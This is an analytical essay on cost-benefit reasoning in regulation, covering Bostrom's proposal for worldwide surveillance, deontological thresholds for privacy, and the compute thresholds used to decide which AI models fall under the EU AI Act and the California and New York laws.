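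The judgement is also crude because it depends on an industry's finances. Under a feasibility test, a very profitable industry may have to spend a fortune to remove a barely significant risk, while a struggling one may leave a much larger risk in place because it could not survive the expense. A cost-benefit test would sometimes be stricter with the struggling industry, and would favour closing it if the harm it did outweighed the value of everything it produced. Keating himself notes a similar exception, that feasible precaution can protect people less than cost-justified precaution would where an activity was never worth its risks. A legislature that prefers feasibility because it cares about workers' lungs should therefore also want a comparison of costs and benefits, if only to find the industries where the feasibility test is too lenient.

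## Worldwide surveillance: a cheap means with high moral costs

The cotton manufacturers complained mainly about money, but hardly anyone who dislikes the idea of worldwide surveillance dislikes it because of the expense. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system that would watch everybody on Earth all the time, and suggests that it might soon cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

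### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

His main illustration is the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. But suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the students it sent home would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have found the secret too. It could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but both were too common to collect. Harsh punishment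 would not have deterred people who were willing to die.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. If technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

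Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, at least 80 cities would be destroyed even if the police stopped 99 per cent of them. Ordinary policing never comes close to that success rate, so he looks for something far more intrusive.

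### The surveillance system and its economic cost

He calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag." Its cameras and microphones point in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers.

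Bostrom estimates that if monitoring one person came to cost around $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that the system would plausibly save money overall, because countries would need fewer ordinary police, courts and prisons.

The true economic cost could be higher, since it includes lost innovation. Bostrom himself worries that people who believe everything is on the record would become "guarded and blandly conventional", and such people would presumably invent less. Still, a break-even calculation shows how little the economic cost matters here. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, the minimum in his definition, and value each death at $1 million, a tenth of the American figure, since most of the world is much poorer. (This stretches the value of a statistical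 life well beyond the small risks it comes from.)

| What each person would have to receive each year to accept the tag | Total yearly cost | Fall in the yearly probability of catastrophe needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $1.1 trillion | 0.09 percentage points |
| $1,000 | $9.1 trillion | 0.8 percentage points |
| $10,000 | $81 trillion | 6.8 percentage points |

Nobody knows the true probability or the right figure for the first column. The result depends on these two numbers, and the $140 hardly affects it.

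### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, roughly in proportion to its probability. Other reasons may outweigh this one, and he does not judge whether they do. He says little about the drawbacks but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor.

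A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often misread Bostrom, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone invents something like a pathogen that lets one malicious person kill billions. The correction is mostly right, but Bostrom claims slightly more. He also holds that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a *general* capacity to cope with easy mass destruction, and that in some scenarios it would need the system before the invention arrived. A working system would take years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead, so he considers building it early and leaving most of it switched off.

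He would also start with more limited measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, track dangerous materials, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. These measures cover only some of the possible black balls. The Panopticon has gaps too, because watching citizens does little about a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. A Panopticon that worked perfectly would be effective against mass destruction by individuals and small groups, but other dangers would also require a strong form of global governance.

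### Moral cost as a price

The simplest way to count the loss of privacy and liberty is to subtract it from the benefit, as with the battery licence. Suppose a surveillance measure has an expected benefit of 100 and an economic cost of 10, and an analyst sets the moral cost at 50. The net benefit is 100 − 10 − 50 = 40, so the measure passes a cost-benefit test, as it would with any moral cost below 90.

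As in Kelman's point about clean air, the price will be higher if the analyst asks what people would accept to give up their privacy rather than what they would pay to keep it. But some critics think that even a high price misses what is wrong with surveillance. Zamir and Medina (2017), in *Deontological Morality and Economic Analysis of Law*, observe that welfare economics, at least in its basic form, gives no intrinsic value to prohibitions on actively harming people, lying to them or breaking promises, so such acts count against a policy only through their effects. If a government hid its cameras so well that nobody felt watched, an analyst who counted only distress would put the moral cost close to zero, and the secret system would score better than an open one. The analyst could fix this by asking what people would pay to avoid the cameras if they knew about them, but the wrong would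 still depend on how much people would mind.

### Moral cost as a constraint

The alternative is to treat privacy as a constraint, a limit on what a government may do to people even for a good purpose. Philosophers call moral theories with such constraints deontological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists as a strength of these theories that they forbid acts such as killing the innocent even when good consequences would follow. An absolute constraint would rule out the Panopticon whatever the danger, which is hard to accept if 80 cities would otherwise be lost. Moderate or "threshold" deontologists therefore hold that a constraint may be overridden once enough is at stake.

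The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina try to make this idea precise in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010). They keep economists' method of adding up costs and benefits, but when a rule infringes a constraint, they use a threshold function to decide whether the rule is permissible. In a reply to critics a year later, they list the areas of law in which they had tried this "constrained" cost-benefit analysis, including freedom of speech and the fight against terrorism.

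A threshold can be additive or multiplicative. Let *B* be the benefit, *C* the economic cost and *H* the harm to the people whose rights the measure infringes. In simple form, the measure is permissible only if

additive: B − C > K

multiplicative: B − C > m × H

where *K* is a fixed amount and *m* is a number greater than 1. In the example, an additive threshold of 200 blocks the measure, because its net benefit before moral costs is only 90. If the economic cost stays at 10, the measure becomes permissible once its benefit exceeds 210. A multiplicative threshold with *m* = 4 and a harm of 50 gives the same result, since 4 × 50 = 200.

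The two forms diverge when the size of the scheme changes. Suppose the harm is 5 if the government monitors one city, 50 for a country and 500 for the world.

| Area under surveillance | Harm | Net benefit needed if the harm is a price | With an additive threshold of 200 | With a multiplier of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 5 | 5 | 200 | 20 |
| Country | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| World | 500 | 500 | 200 | 2,000 |

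The fixed threshold is very strict for the city scheme and far too lax for the worldwide one, where it requires less benefit than simply subtracting the harm would. Anyone who applies a fixed threshold to schemes of different sizes should therefore subtract the harm as well, so that the condition becomes B − C − H > K.

### Is a threshold just a higher price?

For a single yes-or-no decision, a fixed threshold of 200 gives the same answer as a price of 200. But a price measures only how much worse off surveillance makes people, while a threshold also reflects the strength of the government's duty not to surveil them. The threshold can therefore be 200 even when people lose only 50.

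The choice also affects which benefits count. Wonnell (2011) writes in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, a critical article on Zamir and Medina's book, that they give lives lexical priority over money, which means that no sum of money can outweigh a life. If a similar rule protected privacy, only the prevention of grave harm could help to justify the tags. Bostrom's savings on prisons and courts would not count, whereas they would count in full if privacy had a price.

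A constraint also limits what the government itself may do. Suppose police cameras would invade people's privacy less than the blackmailers and stalkers they would stop. If the loss of privacy is only a harm to be weighed against others, the cameras are justified if they reduce the total loss. But if privacy is a constraint, the government may not invade innocent people's privacy merely to prevent others from invading it more.

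A threshold also needs a baseline from which to measure net benefit. Suppose the danger grows, and the surveillance measure now has a benefit of 300 and a cost of 10. Its net benefit of 290 passes the threshold of 200. But if controls on laboratories would achieve a net benefit of 150 without infringing anyone's rights, surveillance adds only 140, which is below the threshold. The comparison with laboratory controls seems right, because people would get only that extra 140 in exchange for their privacy. It also makes Bostrom's modest proposals more important than they look, since each one that works reduces what the Panopticon would add and makes it less likely to pass the threshold.

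### The charge of arbitrariness

Why should the threshold be 200, and not 150 or 900? The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has raised this objection against threshold deontology in general. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) reports Alexander's worry that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports them. Moore answers that this depends on how one understands a more basic issue for deontology, which may be what a constraint is. If a constraint is a rule that excludes consequences from the decision, it is odd that they should start to count at 210. If it is a very weighty reason against an act, the threshold is the point at which other reasons outweigh it, and a deontologist needs no special excuse for having one.

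That reply defends having a threshold but not any particular number. The defender can fairly say that assigning numerical values to harms is no better, since nobody can show that the harm of a life under surveillance should be valued at 50 rather than 70. Refusing to name a threshold doesn't help, because a government that faces the choice will set one anyway.

Wonnell has a more specific complaint about multipliers. Someone might think it right to kill ten innocent people only if doing so saves at least ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same ratio would forbid killing 10 million people to save the whole human race of 7 billion, because that is only 700 to 1. So a single multiplier doesn't fit most people's judgements at very large scales, and the Panopticon is a case on that scale. Zamir and Medina could let the multiplier fall as the stakes rise, or have a separate rule for threats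 to humanity. Either change would fit the cases better, but officials would have to choose another number.

Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues that moderate constraints lead to cases in which two acts are each wrong although doing both is permissible. Surveillance can provide an example. Suppose a camera programme in the north of a country takes privacy worth 10 from each northerner and gives each southerner protection worth 15, and a programme in the south does the reverse. Each programme harms one group for a somewhat larger benefit to the other, which a constraint forbids, but together they leave everybody better off by 5. Huemer thinks that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone, solves the puzzle most naturally. A deontologist can reply that the government should judge the two programmes as a package, because everybody gains from the package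 and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else.

This reply raises a problem, because the Panopticon also combines a burden with a benefit, in that everyone wears a tag and everyone gets protection. Wonnell asks whether constraints should yield whenever everybody would expect to gain from suspending them. If they should, then in a sufficiently dangerous world nobody might have grounds to object to the Panopticon. In practice, some people would expect to lose, such as dissidents or members of a minority that the police already distrust. Wonnell also worries that officials will infringe rights on the theory that people would have agreed to it at some earlier stage, and suspects that the idea of inalienable rights often expresses this fear.

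### Whether privacy and safety share a scale

Both methods seem to measure privacy and lives on one scale, and perhaps no such scale exists. This objection conflates two ideas. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Wonnell points out that an analyst can add values up only if they are both commensurable and comparable.

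Incommensurability is the milder problem. People often rank things without a common unit, as when someone decides that a friendship matters more than a holiday. Nearly everyone would accept a bag search at an airport to prevent a bombing and refuse a camera in the bedroom to catch people who drop litter, without putting a dollar value on privacy. A legislature could also set a threshold in the unit of the benefit alone, such as forbidding universal monitoring unless it is expected to save at least a million lives a year. This roughly implies an exchange rate between privacy and lives, but only at one point, and the legislature needn't assume that the same rate applies to every other decision.

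Incomparability is a more serious problem for a cost-benefit test. If a safe life under constant watch is neither better nor worse than a free life in danger, no price or threshold can be correct, and the test cannot settle the choice. But incomparability is most plausible in a middle range of cases, and much less so where the loss of privacy is trivial or the danger is overwhelming. In the middle range, it may be sensible to let voters or their representatives decide, without presenting the decision as the result of a calculation.

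### Whether constraints apply to governments

Some philosophers and lawyers accept constraints for private people but think officials should do the most good. One argument for this view is that governments never merely allow harm. Wonnell cites Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who argued in 2005 that a government acts when it lets a factory pollute, because it gives the factory a legal right to do so. By the same reasoning, a government that refuses to monitor people gives plotters a right to work unobserved and bears responsibility for what they do. If governments are always acting, a rule against *actively* harming people gives them no guidance.

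Zamir and Medina answer, in a passage Wonnell quotes, that a government can have both a duty to promote everyone's well-being and a duty not to actively harm people. A doctor has both duties and may not kill one patient to save two. Robert Nozick went further, holding that what people may not do to one another limits what they may do through a state. If your neighbours may not hang a camera round your neck, it is not obvious why voting for it would give them the right, though a danger large enough to pass the threshold might permit it with or without a vote.

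Zamir and Medina treat governments differently in one respect. Deontologists usually also believe in options, which are permissions to do less than the most good when doing more would demand too great a sacrifice. You may keep your savings, for example, even if a charity could do more good with them. Zamir and Medina hold that constraints apply to public decisions but options do not, and Wonnell disputes this. The disagreement matters for a worldwide scheme because a country with options could say that it would rather run some risk than live under surveillance. Bostrom considers a state that refuses the necessary safeguards because it values privacy too highly, and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The comparison has some force, because a pandemic that starts in one country could, in his scenario, kill billions elsewhere, and an option to bear a risk oneself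 does not include permission to impose it on everybody else.

### The risk of tyranny

Surveillance on this scale would also help a despot crush any rebellion and help an intolerant majority find everyone who lives or thinks differently. This danger is partly a matter of consequences, so the analyst should include it when estimating the benefit, however they count moral costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Panopticon would lower the chance of devastation this century from 10 to 2 per cent but raise the chance of a lasting worldwide tyranny from 5 to 15 per cent. Because it would add 10 percentage points to the risk of tyranny and remove only 8 from the risk of devastation, it would do more good than harm only if such a tyranny were less than four-fifths as bad as devastation. An analyst who left out the risk of tyranny would get a wildly misleading answer.

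Bostrom first replies that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before the system operates, and could release to each official only the information that official needs. He admits that how likely this is to work in practice needs further study. He also argues that a well-meant project in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a worse project that a frightened government would start in a crisis. That is possible, but the frightened government might instead take over the finished system. Bostrom himself quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for anyone who wanted to misuse it. Finally, he replies that the protection might be worth some added risk of tyranny. On his own account of the dangers, this is far from certain. In a footnote he imagines rulers who have robots to do the work and an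 AI police force that no revolt could overcome. Such rulers could kill much of their own population without losing much themselves. That would count as devastation under his definition, and the Panopticon would have helped to make it possible.

Officials can also abuse the thresholds. Wonnell argues that they have great freedom to decide which acts a constraint covers and when the benefits are large enough to override it, and cites Christopher Kutz's concern that moderate deontology in government would lead to too much torture. An official who wants the cameras can raise the estimated danger until it exceeds 210, but this would be easier under an ordinary cost-benefit test, where the estimate has to reach only 60. A legislature can make abuse harder by fixing the threshold in advance and letting courts review the estimate, though judges would struggle to check a secret forecast about a weapon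 that nobody has built. For powers this hard to take back, that difficulty is an argument for a nearly absolute ban until the evidence is public.

### Nussbaum's tragic question

A government may wrong the people it watches even if the danger is real, the estimate was made honestly and the measure passes the test. Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis addresses the obvious question. In the example with a price, the analyst reports a net benefit of 40, which hides the loss of 50. Officials who use a threshold can overlook the loss in the same way if they assume that a permissible infringement leaves them nothing to answer for.

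Nussbaum argues that facing the tragic question helps people think about how to design a society in which such choices arise less often. This is a practical answer to an economist who might say that further regret achieves nothing once the government has chosen the best option. A government that had asked the tragic question would compensate people the system wrongly accused, and would make its surveillance powers expire unless the legislature renewed them. It would also keep funding the purely protective work that Bostrom recommends, such as monitoring disease outbreaks and improving air filtration, because better defences against a pathogen would weaken the case for making everyone wear a tag.

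## Compute thresholds: choosing which AI models to regulate

Bostrom's system would monitor everyone because nobody can tell in advance who is dangerous. AI regulators face a smaller version of this problem. Companies release many models, most of them harmless, and a thorough safety review costs too much to run on all of them. The European Union, California and New York have therefore each adopted a compute threshold, which brings an AI model or its developer under a rule if training the model used more than a set amount of computation. These thresholds cost little to apply, but they cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

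### Measuring training computation

An AI model is essentially a large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run data through the model and adjust the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which is enormous and usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (calculations on numbers with a decimal point). It measures an amount of work, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about a thousand chips would need a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

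The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. A developer can start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they run in seconds, *H* each chip's peak operations per second, and *U* the share of that peak the chips reach. One image generator in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half their peak, the total was about 10^23 operations.

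For many language models, a developer can instead use the size of the model and of its training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

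Deciding what to count is harder than doing the multiplication. The Commission counts the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and generating private artificial training data, including samples the developer discards. It leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. But a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported industry estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for all training after the main run, and many observers expected the share to grow. The broader count now looks better, and the two American laws also use a broad count.

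### Why computation is a proxy for capability

Researchers have found that a model's error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computation to train it, along with more data and parameters. These relationships are known as scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 training operations.

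More capable models tend to be riskier. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, can help attackers as well as defenders. People also rely more on capable models, so a failure does more damage. Computation is only loosely related to capability, and capability to danger, as Heim and Koessler accept. They defend computation as a proxy mainly because it is practical. A developer can estimate the total computation before training begins, and a company that rents out the chips can help to verify it without learning trade secrets. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small firms and universities.

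### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue condition | None | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
| Duties of every developer above the compute threshold | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack | Publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
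| Extra duties of large developers | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | The same, and also file a statement with the state and share its administrative costs |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Timing | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |

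The European threshold creates a presumption. Under the Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and officials presume that a model above 10^25 operations does. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, but must carry out the duties while the Commission decides, and cannot rely on safety measures it has adopted. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. (A lower threshold of 10^23 helps to decide which models count as "general-purpose" at all, and brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright.)

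According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market.

The American laws rely more on public disclosure. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into two tiers. The upper tier, "large frontier developers", consists of those whose revenues, including affiliates' revenues, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety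 and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same tiers. In both states, the main civil penalties apply only to the upper tier.

Revenue therefore matters almost as much as computation. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold little could train the world's most powerful model and still avoid the heavier duties. New York reached this position by compromise. Its bill originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a later amendment that defined large developers by revenue instead of computation and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to their present level.

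### Whether anyone assessed the thresholds

The original impact assessment for the European Union's AI Act could not have compared the threshold of 10^25 operations with any other figure, because it was written for the Commission's 2021 proposal. Lawmakers adopted the threshold later, when the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

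The American laws contain no estimate of what their threshold would cost or save, and it is unclear whether either state published one separately. The 10^26 figure had already appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause catastrophes. The bill's supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

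SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must consider thresholds in other laws, the views of interested parties, and how early, simply and verifiably a developer can tell whether the law applies. Costs and benefits are not on the list. A strict cost-benefit test would have blocked these thresholds for lack of figures on costs and benefits, whether or not the thresholds were efficient.

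### Two kinds of error

An invented example shows what an assessment would have to compare. Suppose 8 of the models released in a year need scrutiny. A low threshold covers 40 models, including all 8, and a high one covers 10, including 6 of the 8. Each review costs $5 million.

| Threshold | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models reviewed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
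| Low | 40 | 0 | 32 | $200 million |
| High | 10 | 2 | 4 | $50 million |

If the aim is to find all 8 dangerous models, only the low threshold is effective. If 6 are enough, both are effective and the high one is cost-effective. The low threshold costs $150 million more and finds 2 more dangerous models, so it is more efficient than the high one only if reviewing those 2 averts more than $75 million of expected harm per model. The low threshold's average cost of $25 million per dangerous model found is misleading, because it includes the 6 models that the high threshold would have found anyway.

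Whether a review averts $75 million of harm depends on how much it reduces the chance of an accident and how bad the accident would be. In SB 53, catastrophic property damage starts at $1 billion. For an accident of that size, reviewing each extra model would have to lower the probability by 7.5 percentage points, which is a large effect for a review to have. For an accident costing $100 billion, a reduction of 0.075 percentage points would be enough. People who disagree about how bad an AI accident could be will therefore disagree about the threshold, even if they accept every other number in the example.

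The example also leaves out the limited time that officials would spend reviewing harmless models. The European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all 36 worked on reviews, there would be 3.6 people per model for 10 models, but only 0.9 for 40. With a fixed staff, a low threshold might cover every dangerous model but make the review of each one worse.

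### Heim and Koessler's reply to Hooker

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that she identifies real challenges, but reply that she pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be an initial filter that determines which developers have to notify the government and test their models. The test results should then determine which safety measures are necessary. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

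The reply deals well with over-inclusion. If the tests are good, they will clear a harmless model above the threshold, and the only loss is the cost of testing. It deals less well with under-inclusion, because later tests can't catch a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that the link between computation and risk is likely to weaken gradually, and that regulators should update their thresholds and add other measures. Hooker's warning about obsolescence therefore remains important, though how much it matters depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast governments respond.

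### How thresholds go out of date

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, every nine months, better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 in three years. A capability that once took 10^26 operations would then take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

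Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, or 64-fold over three years. Both rates come from data up to about 2024 and may have changed since. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold that once picked out only the leading models will soon cover many ordinary ones. The same threshold can therefore become too low for a regulator who wants to follow the leading models and too high for one who wants to catch models with a particular dangerous ability.

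Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on AI regulation, write that "frontier AI" can mean either the most advanced models at any given time or all models above some level of danger. A threshold for the most advanced models should rise as those models grow, while a threshold for dangerous models should fall as algorithms improve. The European definition of systemic risk follows the first meaning, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when a competitor releases a better one.

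The European threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version of the Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also supported a revision.

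It is uncertain how many models that covers. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. If that figure is right, the European threshold looks more like the low threshold in the example than the high one. The number of models above 10^26 is harder to establish. In 2025, outsiders did not know whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 had crossed that threshold.

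### Distillation and other ways around the count

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3. Its Chinese developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of training the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too, because companies would otherwise have a reason to shift computation into whatever the rules exempt.

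The Commission decided the opposite. Developers in Europe count the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and the student took 5 × 10^24, including the generation of its data. The student is below the threshold, although counting the teacher's training would put it well above. The Commission's choice has some merit, because one teacher can have dozens of students, many of them small and harmless, and counting the teacher's training each time would put them all above the threshold. But Europe must then rely on officials to notice a capable student below the threshold and designate it individually.

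Companies can also arrange their work to stay below a threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. As a partial remedy, Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for computation and spending, and exceeding either would trigger the rules. A developer that replaced machine-generated data with human work would use less computation but spend more, so it could still exceed the spending threshold.

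### Computation after training

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. The company had trained the model to reason at length before answering, and it did better when it had more time to reason. Computation spent on answering questions, known as inference compute, can therefore raise a model's performance without changing the amount of compute used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Other leading companies soon copied OpenAI's training approach.

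This is good evidence that a training threshold can miss capable models, but weaker evidence that those models were dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that the models "may well have somewhat dangerous capabilities". They also point out that a developer can run hundreds of small models together, and that nobody should assume the combination is safer than one large model.

Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem, because the threshold would then measure popularity more than ability. Over a popular chatbot's lifetime, answering questions may take far more computation than training it did. Popularity matters for some risks, such as a fault that affects millions of users at once, but not for others, such as one terrorist using a model in secret.

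### Testing for capabilities instead

A law could instead apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous capability, such as helping a novice to make a weapon. Heim and Koessler agree that such tests track risk better than computation does. But models would have to be tested before anyone knew whether the law applied to them. At $5 million each, as in the example, reviewing 1,000 models would cost $5 billion and find the same 8 dangerous models that the low threshold finds for $200 million. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece, argues that such a rule would crush start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that were never likely to be dangerous.

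Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more serious objection that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under the law. Governments depend heavily on what developers discover about their own models, so the law could leave governments with less of the information they need to apply it. Capabilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of the risks may first appear.

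These objections are much weaker when capability tests supplement a compute threshold than when they are the only trigger. The European power to designate individual models works this way. Most developers below the threshold have no tests to run under it, and officials can still act if a small model turns out to be unusually capable. They could use such a power to bring the two missed models in the example under the law, but they would have to find them first, and with a small staff they may do so only after an accident.

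### Regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's size to decide whether to regulate it. Their example is a law that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI, though they leave the exact figure open. American law treats many banks and insurers in a similar way, because financial products change quickly and a safe product can become risky when the firm behind it makes a mistake.

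Some dangers come from the company rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or employ someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have one model that acts skilfully on its own but has little knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has too much, which become dangerous when they work together. A law that regulates developers can require precautions against all of this. It can also avoid having to define when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company reports at regular intervals on everything it is building.

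The obvious way to evade such a law is to divide a company into several smaller ones. But courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and there are so few leading AI developers that an attempt would be conspicuous. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned about under-inclusion, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leading ones, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss them. Restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models might then be necessary. These would threaten personal liberty, so some of the moral objections to the Panopticon would apply to them too, and they might not work without international cooperation.

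In the example, a developer trigger would cover either of the two missed models if it came from a company already under the law, but not if it came from a small newcomer. This seems a reasonable trade while a handful of large companies make the most dangerous models, but it gets worse as algorithms improve and cheaper projects catch up.

The American laws already combine the two approaches. A developer comes under SB 53 by training one sufficiently large model, but the framework it must publish also covers its security, internal governance and private use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. Their spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with few sales better than California's revenue test does, because research spending is more closely related to what makes a developer dangerous.

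### Matching the threshold to the duty

The cost of covering a harmless model depends on what the regulation requires its developer to do. In the table, the two thresholds are the same as in the example, and only the developer's duty differs.

| Duty | Cost per model | Extra cost of the low threshold | Harm the duty must avert per extra dangerous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the regulator | $50,000 | $1.5 million | $750,000 |
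| Carry out a safety review | $5 million | $150 million | $75 million |
| Delay the release | $100 million | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

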